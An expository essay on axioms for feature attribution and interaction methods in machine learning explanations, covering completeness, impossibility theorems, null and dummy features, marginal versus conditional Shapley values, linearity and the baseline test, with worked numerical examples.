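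Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention that one could make some of these methods complete by multiplying all attributions by the same factor. This would preserve the ranking of the features, or reverse it if the factor were negative. Completeness is therefore a weak requirement by itself, because a method that highlights the wrong features could be rescaled to satisfy it and still highlight them.

The Shapley interaction index uses a baseline but does not satisfy completeness. It averages the joint effect of a group over the different sets of other features present. In the running example it gives 5.5, 2.5 and 2 to the single features, 6 to the pair {1, 2}, 3 to each of the other pairs and 6 to the trio. These values add up to 28, although the output rose by only 10. The values for single features are their Shapley values, which already add up to 10, and the values for larger groups count the joint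 effects again. We can still use the index to find which pairs interact most, but we can't read its values as shares of the change.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They prove that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP (a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values), can fail to do better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves.

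We can't learn from a complete attribution alone whether a slight increase in a feature would raise the output. Suppose two models each have a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The first returns x/2. The second returns x up to 1.5 and 3 − x after that. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. But a slight increase in x from 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

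Linearity, in the special sense used by Bilodeau and colleagues, extends this to many features. It means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. With completeness, the method must then give every feature the change in its own function, and we can repeat the construction for any of them.

The argument also requires two conditions. First, the question must concern the model's behaviour near the input, while the attribution also depends on the model's output further away. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave differently near the input but get the same attributions because differences elsewhere compensate. Neural networks easily meet this second condition, and the two functions above need only one or two straight pieces.

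To compare attributions with guessing, we can use a test that takes the attributions and returns yes or no, perhaps with some randomness. Its true positive rate is the probability of a yes when yes is correct, and its true negative rate is the probability of a no when no is correct, each taken for the least favourable model. If two models have identical attributions but different correct answers, the test returns yes for both with the same probability p. The true positive rate is then at most p and the true negative rate at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1. Ignoring the model and guessing yes with probability p gives a sum of exactly 1.

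The theorems cover several practical uses of attributions, including recourse, where a person wants to know what to change to get a better decision, and the search for spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on. In that search, an attribution of zero can mislead. For example, the function (x − 1)² equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so if one point is the baseline and the other is the input, a complete method gives x an attribution of zero, even though the model depends only on x.

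Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which they say can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the one-feature example, one extra evaluation at 2.1 is enough to tell x/2 and 3 − x apart, since the first gives 1.05 and the second gives 0.9.

### What defenders can answer

The theorems limit what we can infer from attribution scores. They don't show that the axioms contradict each other, since the Shapley value satisfies both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey, however, report the theorems as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

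*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, because equally good models may then produce different rankings. A ranking has no amounts that could add up to F(x) − F(x'), so this result doesn't count against completeness as an accounting rule.

Defenders can also point out that the theorems describe the worst case. A trained network isn't an arbitrary function, and attributions may reveal more if we know that it's simple. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It starts from all functions in a given class that make the same prediction at the input, and keeps only those that also have the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining functions form a less complex class, measured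 by how well its functions can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

This defence is least useful for the models people most want explained, because a model known to be simple needs less explaining. Günther and colleagues add that a developer could disclose how simple or robust a model is, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input, either of which would provide information that completeness doesn't.

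Giving up completeness doesn't solve the problem either. The gradient isn't complete, and Günther and colleagues show that it is also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, though it becomes informative if slopes and curvature are known to be small. *Prospector Heads* (2024) introduces an attribution method for large models that deliberately avoids completeness and linearity, partly because of the impossibility theorems. Its token scores don't have to add up to the prediction, so the theorems don't apply to it, but that isn't evidence that the scores support better inferences.

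The best defence is that a complete attribution only divides up the change in output between the baseline and the input, and there's no reason why that division should predict the effect of a slight further increase. Sarpong and Commey point out that different baselines answer different questions. If we move the baseline in the one-feature example from 0 to 1.9, a complete method gives 0.05 for x/2 and −0.1 for the other model, and the signs now match the effect of a small increase. But a baseline of 1.9 hardly represents an absent feature when the input is 2. A distant baseline is better for measuring what the feature contributed by being present, but we need a nearby one to find out what a small change would do.

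This defence means giving up some popular uses of attributions. Even when attributions satisfy completeness, a large negative attribution for income doesn't imply that a slightly higher income would help a rejected loan applicant. The applicant would learn more from the model's output at the higher income.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed on these functions. It contrasts this result with the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, which rely on a rich class of models. Group attributions still can't distinguish x/2 from the function that turns down at 1.5, because each function has only one feature and so only one non-empty group.

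## Null features and additive dummy features

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among features. For single features, the null feature axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), requires zero attribution for any feature that the function doesn't mathematically depend on. It complements Sensitivity(a), which requires a non-zero attribution for a feature when changing it alone changes the output.

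In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) call xᵢ a null feature if the function doesn't depend on it, meaning that changing xᵢ alone never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. For example, if x₁x₂ is treated as a function of three features, feature 3 is null. The running example has no null features.

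Many methods satisfy the axiom. Integrated Gradients gives a null feature zero attribution because the partial derivative of F with respect to that feature is zero everywhere. The Shapley value does too, because switching the feature on never changes the output. The plain gradient also satisfies the axiom, although it fails Sensitivity(a).

Even a crude method can satisfy the axiom, for example by dividing F(x) − F(x') equally among all the features on which F depends. This method also satisfies completeness, but in the running example it gives each feature 10/3, regardless of how F depends on it.

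### Groups that contain a null feature

For interactions, the axiom assigns zero to every group that contains a null feature. If x₁x₂ is treated as a function of three features, feature 3 is null, so {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} all get zero. The pair {1, 2} can still have a non-zero value, even though it is a subset of {1, 2, 3}.

A value of zero makes sense for the trio only because an interaction excludes the effects of smaller groups. Otherwise the trio's value should include the effect of {1, 2}.

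With n features, a single null feature rules out 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, just over half. The axiom doesn't determine how to divide the change among the rest. For example, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, x₁x₂ rises by 1. A method could satisfy both axioms by giving all of this change to {1, 2}, or by giving half to {1} and half to {2}. The baseline test, discussed later, rules out the second option.

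### Three conditions called "dummy"

Many papers call a null feature a dummy, but they use the same word for two broader conditions.

In game theory, a dummy is usually a player who adds nothing to any group. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) writes this as v(S) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every group S, where v(S) is what the group achieves. With a fixed baseline, v(S) is F(x_S), so the condition means that switching feature j from its baseline value to its input value never changes the output when every other feature is at its own baseline or input value.

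*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses a broader condition from earlier work by Grabisch and Roubens. A feature is an additive dummy if switching it always changes the output by the same amount, possibly zero, whichever other features are present. The paper's axiom assigns that amount to the feature itself and zero to every larger group containing it.

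The following functions separate the three conditions. The baseline is (0, 0), the input is (1, 1), and all entries concern feature 1.

| Function | Effect of switching | Null feature | No switching effect | Additive dummy | Shapley value | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ + x₁(x₁ − 1)x₂ | 0 | no | yes | yes | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₂ + 2x₁ | 2 | no | no | yes | 2 | 2 |
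| x₁x₂ | 0 or 1 | no | no | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The conditions are nested. A null feature never has a switching effect, and a feature without a switching effect is an additive dummy whose effect is zero.

In the second function, the factor x₁(x₁ − 1) is zero at both 0 and 1, but −1/4 halfway between them. The Shapley value therefore gives feature 1 zero, while Integrated Gradients, which also uses the points in between, gives it 1/6 and leaves 5/6 for feature 2. An axiom requiring zero for every feature without a switching effect would exclude Integrated Gradients, but the null feature axiom doesn't, because feature 1 isn't null.

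A feature whose input value equals its baseline value, like feature 3 of the running example under the baseline (0, 0, 1), has no switching effect for any F. The null feature axiom doesn't require such a feature's attribution to be zero, and the method that divides the change equally would still give feature 3 an attribution of 10/3.

The name "dummy" is easy to misread because Dhamdhere and colleagues use it for a feature with no switching effect when they describe the Shapley value, and for an additive dummy when they state their own axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call their null feature axiom "similar" to Dhamdhere and colleagues' dummy axiom, but the two have different consequences. For x₂ + 2x₁, the additive dummy axiom gives 2 to feature 1 and zero to the pair. The null feature axiom alone requires nothing, since neither feature is null. It leads to the same values only when combined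 with completeness and linearity, which then determine the values for any sum of one-feature functions.

### Which inputs count

The definition of a null feature doesn't involve the baseline, so a null feature is null for every baseline. It does depend on which inputs we consider. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give each feature a range and include every combination of values within those ranges, even combinations that couldn't occur.

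Sundararajan and colleagues didn't need to consider whether such combinations are realistic, but this matters when features are related. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Suppose an insurance model adds 50 to the premium for such a person and otherwise ignores the licence. The licence never changes a real customer's premium, but the axiom still allows it to receive credit because it isn't a null feature over all combinations.

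If two features always have equal values in the data, the models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ return the same output for every input that can occur, so we can't determine from those inputs which feature a model ignores. To find out, we have to give the model an input in which the two features differ, even though such an input never occurs.

### Credit for ignored features

The choice of inputs becomes a practical dispute when a method averages over data instead of using a fixed baseline. To define the output for a group S, such a method keeps the features in S at their actual values and averages over the others. There are two common ways to do this:

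- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the other features come from the whole population.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where they come only from people who match the applicant on the features in S.

Here f is the model, X is a randomly chosen person's features and E is the average. Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version for SHAP in 2017 but approximated it with the marginal one. With either version, the Shapley values add up to f(x) minus the model's average output.

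A hypothetical credit model gives 10 points to applicants with a permanent job and ignores whether they own a home. Half the population has a permanent job, half owns a home, and 90% have either both or neither. An applicant with both scores 10 and the average score is 5, which leaves 5 points to divide between the two features.

| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
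| None | 5 | 5 |
| Job | 10 | 10 |
| Home | 5 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The conditional average for home ownership is 9 because 90% of homeowners have permanent jobs. Learning about the home raises the expected score by 4 if we learn it before the job, and by 0 if we learn it after. Home ownership therefore gets a conditional Shapley value of 2, and the job gets 3. The marginal Shapley values are 0 for home ownership and 5 for the job.

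For an applicant with a permanent job but no home, the conditional values are 7 for the job and −2 for home ownership. The explanation attributes a 2-point reduction to the lack of a home, although the model would give the applicant the same score if they owned one.

The credit for home ownership depends on the correlation, which is 0.8 in this example. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but when the features are perfectly correlated, the conditional method gives 2.5 to each. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this extreme case to show that a feature can receive credit even if the model does not use it.

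The Shapley value still satisfies its dummy axiom here. In the conditional column, home ownership isn't a dummy in the game defined by v, because adding it to the empty group raises v from 5 to 9. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the axiom holds for v, but people explaining a model care whether it holds for f. The Shapley value's uniqueness theorem doesn't help choose between the methods, because it applies only after someone has chosen v.

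### Explaining the model

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version with a causal argument. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever caused those features in the world. We can change the home ownership entry on the application while leaving the job entry alone. To calculate the effect, we should therefore draw the other entries from their usual distribution, without adjusting them to fit the changed entry. This gives the marginal average and requires no knowledge of how jobs and home ownership affect each other.

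*The many Shapley values for model explanation* warns that an analyst checking a model for fairness may wrongly conclude from conditional Shapley values that it uses a prohibited feature. The paper also examines a linear model of diabetes progression that uses only three of ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven, while Shapley values with a fixed baseline gave them zero.

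Part of this problem comes from estimating conditional averages from only 442 patients. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, knowing one feature identifies the patient. The first feature we learn therefore gets the whole attribution, and averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution. Averaging over similar patients reduces this problem, though it's unclear how similar they should be. The 2 points in the credit example have a different cause, because they remain even if we know the population exactly.

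Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested marginal and conditional Shapley values on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much more than following the conditional ranking.

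This result is weaker evidence for the marginal ranking than it looks, because the test favours that ranking by construction. The log odds in this model are linear, so a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly that amount. The result does show that the marginal version suits this particular question, since changing a feature that the model ignores can't help an applicant.

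### Explaining the data

Supporters of the conditional version object that marginal averages use unrealistic inputs, such as the under-age licence holder. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites Aas and colleagues as arguing that such inputs can make explanations incorrect when features are highly correlated. Conditional averages use only combinations that occur.

Chen and colleagues think it is sometimes useful to credit features that a model ignores. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index wasn't an input, but it received conditional credit because it correlates with the inputs. A bank could use the same property to detect that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers removed.

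The fairness concern and this proposed use involve different questions. If home ownership were a sensitive feature, the credit model wouldn't use it, but its scores would still average 9 for homeowners and 1 for everyone else. The conditional value reflects this difference but doesn't show whether the model uses the feature directly. With perfect correlation, a model that uses only the job and one that uses only home ownership would have identical conditional values. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find this indirect dependence.

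Their main argument for conditional values comes from biology, where researchers often care more about what affects an outcome than about a particular model. They took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

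Here the null feature axiom would be a disadvantage, because a gene that the model doesn't use may still affect the response. But Chen and colleagues also tried an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated features. With this model, even marginal values divided the credit among those features. So researchers can sometimes keep the axiom and choose a model that better represents what they want to study.

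### Later answers

Rozenfeld argues that conditional values are unsound because they treat correlation as causation. With two features, the conditional values are the average of the values under each causal direction. In the credit example, if having a permanent job affects home ownership, the values are 5 for the job and 0 for the home. If home ownership affects having a permanent job, they are 1 and 4. Averaging the two cases gives the conditional values, 3 for the job and 2 for the home.

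This is a strong objection to reading conditional values as effects. They can still be read as information, because learning that someone owns a home raises the expected score from 5 to 9. Rozenfeld assumes that explanations are ultimately about causes, but someone using a model to study patterns in data need not accept that.

*Causal Shapley Values* uses knowledge of how features influence one another to separate a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. A feature that the model doesn't use can then receive credit for influencing one that it does, but correlation alone isn't enough. The method requires causal knowledge that the marginal version doesn't need.

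*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) changes the axiom instead. A feature must get zero attribution only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data varies with it. Home ownership no longer qualifies, since 45% of people have both a job and a home, but only 5% have a job without a home. This removes the conflict, but the axiom now rarely applies, because the density is constant only if all values of the feature are equally likely, whatever the other features are.

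The dispute remains open in practice. Janzing and colleagues note that SHAP's software for tree models switched to the marginal version, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Unless a report states which version it used, we can't infer from a non-zero Shapley value that the model uses the feature.

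## Linearity, and linearity restricted to zero-interaction functions

Completeness and the null feature axiom apply to one function at a time. Linearity connects the explanations of different functions. For an interaction method I, two functions F and G and any numbers a and b, it requires

I_S(aF + bG) = a · I_S(F) + b · I_S(G)

for every group S, with the same input and baseline throughout. For attributions, S is a single feature.

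### Adding models

Suppose an insurer sets premiums with a weighted ensemble, taking 75% of one model's estimate and 25% of another's. If age contributes $40 to the first estimate and $12 to the second, linearity requires it to contribute $33 to the ensemble's estimate. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom by saying that attributions should preserve any linearity within the network.

Linearity applies to an ensemble only if the ensemble averages the same quantity that the attributions divide among the features. If it averages probabilities but the attributions divide scores, linearity doesn't apply, because the ensemble's score isn't the weighted average of the two models' scores.

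The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients are both linear, because they only add up values or slopes of F with weights that don't depend on F. We can therefore explain a function term by term. For the running example, with the baseline (0, 0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives:

| Term | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −x₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3x₁²x₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
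| 6x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The attributions of different terms can also cancel. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee describe a network in *Explaining Explanations* (2020) whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated Gradients gives the same attributions when both features are on as when both are off. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ behaves like this network. At (1, 1), the first two terms give each feature an attribution of 1, and the product term subtracts 1 from each, leaving both at 0.

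Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek and his co-authors, recovers the lost information by scoring pairs of features. It applies Integrated Gradients twice, first to get one feature's attribution and then to find how much the other feature contributed to that attribution. Both steps are linear, so the pair scores are too.

### The case against linearity

Game theorists usually require only additivity, which is linearity with a = b = 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) objects that the sum of two games has little meaning. It cites a textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call additivity "not nearly so innocent" as the other axioms behind the Shapley value.

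This objection is weaker for models than for games. It may be unclear what it means to play two games at once, but we can add the outputs of two models, as ensembles do.

However, linearity also applies when a network doesn't compute its output as a sum. For example, min(x₁, x₂) = ½(x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|), so linearity ties the attributions of the minimum to those of the absolute difference, even if the network never calculates that difference. A defender can reply that a network that takes the minimum directly computes the same function as an ensemble that adds up the three terms, so they count as the same model and must get the same attributions. If linearity is right for the ensemble, it's then right for the other network too. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to let attributions depend on how the network computes its output, or deny that linearity is right even for ensembles.

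Kumar and colleagues also argue from the example of a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. They consider this uninformative for someone who wants to know which change would move the prediction most. Raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by 0.1 would increase it by only 1%.

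Completeness and symmetry force the equal split even without additivity. The product averages zero unless we know both features, so the two are interchangeable in the game, and symmetry requires interchangeable features to get equal values. An interaction method can avoid the split by giving the whole 1 to the pair.

Kumar and colleagues themselves show what can go wrong without additivity. Their alternative to the Shapley value divides the change equally, like the crude method in the previous section, but only among features with a switching effect. For 9x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, it gives each feature 5, although their effects are 9 and 1. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity seems necessary for saying anything meaningful about an additive model.

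### When the payoff is predictive power

Some critics consider a different use of the Shapley value, which divides up how well a model predicts rather than what it predicts. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why importance should be additive, particularly when features interact. Interactions inside a model don't conflict with linearity, which is about adding whole functions. The Shapley value is linear even for functions such as x₁x₂, which consists only of an interaction.

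The doubt is stronger for predictive power because the argument from ensembles no longer works. The predictive power of a sum of models need not equal the sum of their predictive powers. For example, if one model returns x₁ and another returns −x₁, each may carry information about the outcome, but their sum is always zero and carries none.

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) offers another reading, in which the sum comes from pooling two datasets. A feature's value on the pooled data is the sum of its values on the separate datasets. This works if the payoff is a total over data points and the models stay fixed. Retraining the models on the pooled data usually changes their performance, so the payoffs needn't add up.

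Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, in *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021), argue that the axioms can work against feature selection. Completeness and additivity make the Shapley value an average over models with different sets of features, whereas someone selecting features wants one good model. Suppose two features are copies of each other, either of which explains 60% of the variance on its own, and a third feature explains another 35%. The Shapley values are 30%, 30% and 35%, so the third feature ranks first, even though one of the copies would be the better choice if only one feature could be kept. This is a good reason not to select features by Shapley value, but it isn't an argument against linearity for attributions of a model's output.

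Dropping additivity from the list of axioms may also fail to avoid it, because other axioms can imply it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaced additivity with the requirement that a player's value depend only on what that player adds to each group. The Shapley value, which is additive, is the only method that satisfies this requirement together with completeness and symmetry. In 1980, the economist Roger Myerson instead used balanced contributions, which requires that removing player j change player i's value by as much as removing i changes j's. This condition and completeness are enough to determine the Shapley value, without symmetry or the null player axiom. Anyone who rejects additivity must therefore also reject at least one axiom in each of these two sets.

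### The restricted axiom

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn don't assume full linearity in their theorem on the four axioms. For a full-order method and any group S, they require only that

if I_S(G) = 0, then I_S(F + G) = I_S(F).

The function G is then a zero-interaction function for S, and adding it to F must leave the value of S unchanged. For example, features 1 and 2 are null in the function 100x₃, so the pair {1, 2} has value zero for that function by the null feature axiom. Adding 100x₃ to the running example therefore can't change the value of {1, 2}.

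Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the axiom "linearity of zero-valued functions". The zero is the value that a given method assigns to a given group at a given input and baseline. G itself needn't be zero anywhere near the input, and in the example it equals 100.

For G = x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the joint effect of features 1 and 2 is 1 when feature 3 is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages the two and returns 0, so G is a zero-interaction function for {1, 2} under the index, but not under a method that measures the effect only with feature 3 absent. If feature 3 has the value 0.5 instead of 1, the index returns 0.5, and G is not a zero-interaction function for {1, 2} under either method.

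So a zero-interaction function may contain a strong interaction that the method averages to zero. The restricted axiom does not prevent this, since the index is linear and therefore satisfies it. Whether a method assigns zero to the right functions depends on other axioms.

Full linearity implies the restricted axiom because setting a = b = 1 gives I_S(F + G) = I_S(F) + I_S(G), and the second term is zero.

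### The cube of a linear measure

The restricted axiom doesn't imply full linearity. To see this, start with a linear measure of the interaction between features 1 and 2:

J(F) = F(x_{1,2}) − F(x_{1}) − F(x_{2}) + F(x')

In the running example, J(F) = 8 − 6 − 3 + 4 = 3. Defining the value of the pair as I(F) = J(F)³ gives 27.

The cube of J is zero only when J is zero, so if I(G) = 0, then J(G) = 0. It follows that J(F + G) = J(F) and the cubes are equal too, so the restricted axiom holds. But additivity fails, because the cube is 1 for x₁x₂ and 8 for x₁x₂ + x₁x₂, where additivity requires 2.

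The square of J, its absolute value, and a rule that returns 1 if J is non-zero and 0 otherwise also satisfy the restricted axiom. Completeness, however, rules them out. Cubing the four non-zero effects in the running example gives 8, −1, 27 and 216, which add up to 250 instead of 10.

### What the restricted axiom requires

Although it leaves room for cubes, the restricted axiom has definite consequences. Suppose F and G are both zero-interaction functions for S.

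1. Their sum is one too. Adding G leaves the value of F unchanged, and that value is zero.
2. Their difference is one too. Let H = F − G, so that H + G = F. Adding G to H leaves the value of H unchanged, so H has the same value as F, which is zero.

It follows that if G is a zero-interaction function, so are 2G, 3G and −G, but G/2 need not be. For example, a method could return only the fractional part of the measure J, so that 3 becomes 0 and 3.5 becomes 0.5. Adding a function whose J is a whole number never changes the fractional part, so the restricted axiom holds. This method assigns 0 to x₁x₂ but 0.5 to half of x₁x₂. Under full linearity, half of x₁x₂ would also get 0.

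The axiom also implies that I_S(F₁) = I_S(F₂) whenever F₁ and F₂ differ by a zero-interaction function for S. Functions therefore fall into classes whose members differ only by zero-interaction functions, and the method must give each class a single value. The class of zero-interaction functions gets zero, and every other class can get any non-zero number. The restricted axiom doesn't relate those numbers to one another, even when one function is twice another.

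This assumes that zero-interaction functions exist. A method that gives S the value 1 for every function satisfies the axiom trivially, because no G meets the axiom's condition. The null feature axiom rules out this method, since every feature is null in a constant function.

### Why Lundstrom and Razaviyayn weaken the axiom

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn want to define a pure interaction, a function whose only effect is an interaction among the features in S. In an informal sketch, they split a function into a constant, single-feature effects, pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction, and use full linearity to treat the parts separately. For the formal theorem, they switch to the restricted axiom so that defining a pure interaction requires as few assumptions as possible.

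The running example shows why the restricted axiom is enough. To find the value of {1, 2}, we can discard 4, 2x₁ and −x₂, because each has a null feature in the pair. The baseline test, described in the next section, lets us discard 6x₁x₂x₃ too, because it is zero whenever feature 3 is absent. That leaves only 3x₁²x₂, a pure interaction of features 1 and 2, so we never have to add two non-zero values for the same group.

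The weaker assumption also makes Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's uniqueness theorem stronger. The theorem rules out any non-linear method that satisfies the restricted axiom and the other three, a possibility that a theorem assuming full linearity would leave open.

### Can a critic of linearity accept it?

The restricted axiom doesn't address the objection that sums of games are meaningless, because F + G is still a sum. The earlier reply about ensembles also applies here, and it's somewhat easier to accept. Even someone unsure how the interactions of two models combine may agree that adding a model with no interaction between two features shouldn't change how strongly those features interact.

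Other critics object to the scale. Someone might want a group's value to grow with the square of its effect, so that a few strong interactions stand out. The restricted axiom allows this, but full linearity does not.

Relative measures violate both linearity and its restricted version. Suppose we report each effect as a percentage of the total size of all effects. In the running example, the sizes are 2, 1, 3 and 6, so the pair {1, 2} gets 3 out of 12, or 25%. If we add 12x₃, which involves neither feature of the pair, the total rises to 24 and the pair's share falls to 12.5%. Anyone who wants to know how much an interaction matters relative to the rest of the model therefore has a reason to reject even the restricted axiom.

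The restricted axiom, completeness, the null feature axiom and the baseline test together imply full linearity, as a later section shows. A critic who accepts the restricted axiom but not full linearity therefore has to reject at least one of the other three. Someone who prefers squared effects has to reject completeness, because the squares in the running example add up to 50, five times the change in output.

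## The baseline test for interactions

Under the fourth axiom, a group of features gets the value zero if it has no effect on its own. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose it for full-order methods. Hold every feature outside a group S at its baseline value, and let the features in S take any values. The baseline test requires that

if F(x_S) is constant for all x, then I_S(F) = 0.

The last term of the running example is G = 6x₁x₂x₃, and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). When feature 3 is 0, G is 0 whatever values features 1 and 2 have, so the pair {1, 2} must get zero. The same is true of the other two pairs and each single feature. By completeness, the trio then gets the whole change of 6.

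The test applies only if a group has no effect at all. In the full running example, setting feature 2 to 0 leaves 4 + 2x₁. Features 1 and 3 don't interact here, but the test doesn't apply to {1, 3} because feature 1 changes the output by itself. The test and the other axioms together still give the pair zero. The terms −x₂, 3x₁²x₂ and 6x₁x₂x₃ are all zero when feature 2 is absent, so their sum passes the test for {1, 3}, and restricted linearity lets us drop it. Feature 3 is null in what remains.

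This step works for any function F and any group S, because we can always separate out what F does when other features are present. Combined with restricted linearity, the test therefore makes the value of S depend only on how F behaves when every feature outside S is absent. This requirement is much stronger than the one the test seems to impose, and critics have reason to object to it.

### The justification

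In cost sharing, an agent who demands nothing doesn't interact with the other agents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn apply this idea to features in four steps:

1. A feature at its baseline value is absent.
2. So if F stays constant while only the features in S vary, those features have no effect when all others are absent.
3. Features that have no effect when all others are absent don't interact in themselves.
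4. The value of S should measure only how its features interact in themselves.

S therefore gets zero. Step 2 follows from step 1, and step 3 is nearly a definition of "in themselves", so a critic is more likely to deny that the baseline represents absence, or that the value of a group should not depend on what happens when other features are present.

The result depends on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0, 1), holding feature 3 at its baseline value turns G into 6x₁x₂, which isn't constant, so the test no longer applies to {1, 2}. It still requires zero for the single features and the other two pairs, since varying any of these groups alone leaves feature 1 or feature 2 at 0. The four axioms now give the pair {1, 2} the whole change of 6 and the trio nothing.

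Suppose G describes a fire that needs fuel, a spark and oxygen. Fuel and a spark together produce no fire if oxygen is absent at the baseline, but they produce the whole fire if the baseline has oxygen at its usual level. The test gives sensible results in both cases, but someone must first decide whether oxygen is one of the things to explain or part of the background.

### Comparison with the single-feature axioms

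For groups of one feature, the baseline test implies the null feature axiom. If F doesn't depend on feature i, then varying feature i alone never changes the output, so {i} gets zero. The converse fails, because a feature can have no effect alone but change the output in combination with others. For larger groups, neither axiom implies the other. The following examples treat each function as having three features, with a baseline of zeros.

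| Function | Group | Null feature axiom | Baseline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | {1} | zero | zero |
| x₁x₂ | {1} | no requirement | zero |
| x₁ | {1, 2} | zero | no requirement |
| x₁x₂x₃ | {1, 2} | no requirement | zero |
| x₁ + x₂ | {1, 2} | no requirement | no requirement |

In the last row, the features don't interact, but neither axiom applies directly. We need restricted linearity to treat x₁ and x₂ separately, and the null feature axiom then assigns the pair a value of zero for each term.

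Sensitivity(a) requires non-zero values, whereas the baseline test requires only zeros, so a method that gives zero to every group passes the baseline test. The two requirements can't conflict at full order. If feature i is the only one that differs from the baseline and the output changes, then F isn't constant when feature i varies alone, so the test doesn't apply to {i}.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) extends both sensitivity axioms to groups. Its version of Sensitivity(b) gives zero to a group if the function depends on none of the group's features. The baseline test implies this, because varying such a group never changes the output. Its version of Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero value for S if the input and baseline differ only in S and their outputs differ. For x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the pair would need a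 non-zero value even though its features don't interact. This requirement suits a score for a group's total effect but not a measure of interaction.

### Why the test requires full order

A method that leaves out the larger groups can't satisfy both the baseline test and completeness. For example, an attribution method scores only single features. If the function is x₁x₂, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, varying either feature while the other stays at 0 leaves the output at 0, so the test requires both scores to be 0. But the output rises by 1 from the baseline to the input, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

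The same problem arises for every order k below the number of features:

1. Take the product of k + 1 features, again with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones.
2. A group of at most k features leaves out at least one factor of the product.
3. That factor stays at 0 when only the group varies, so the product stays at 0 too.
4. The test therefore gives zero to every group that the method scores, and the values add up to 0.
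5. The product rises from 0 to 1, so completeness fails.

With another baseline, the product of the differences xᵢ − xᵢ' gives the same contradiction if each feature in the product differs from its baseline value. The proof uses neither linearity nor the null feature axiom, so weakening those axioms wouldn't remove the contradiction. At full order the contradiction disappears, because one of the scored groups contains all the factors and can receive the change.

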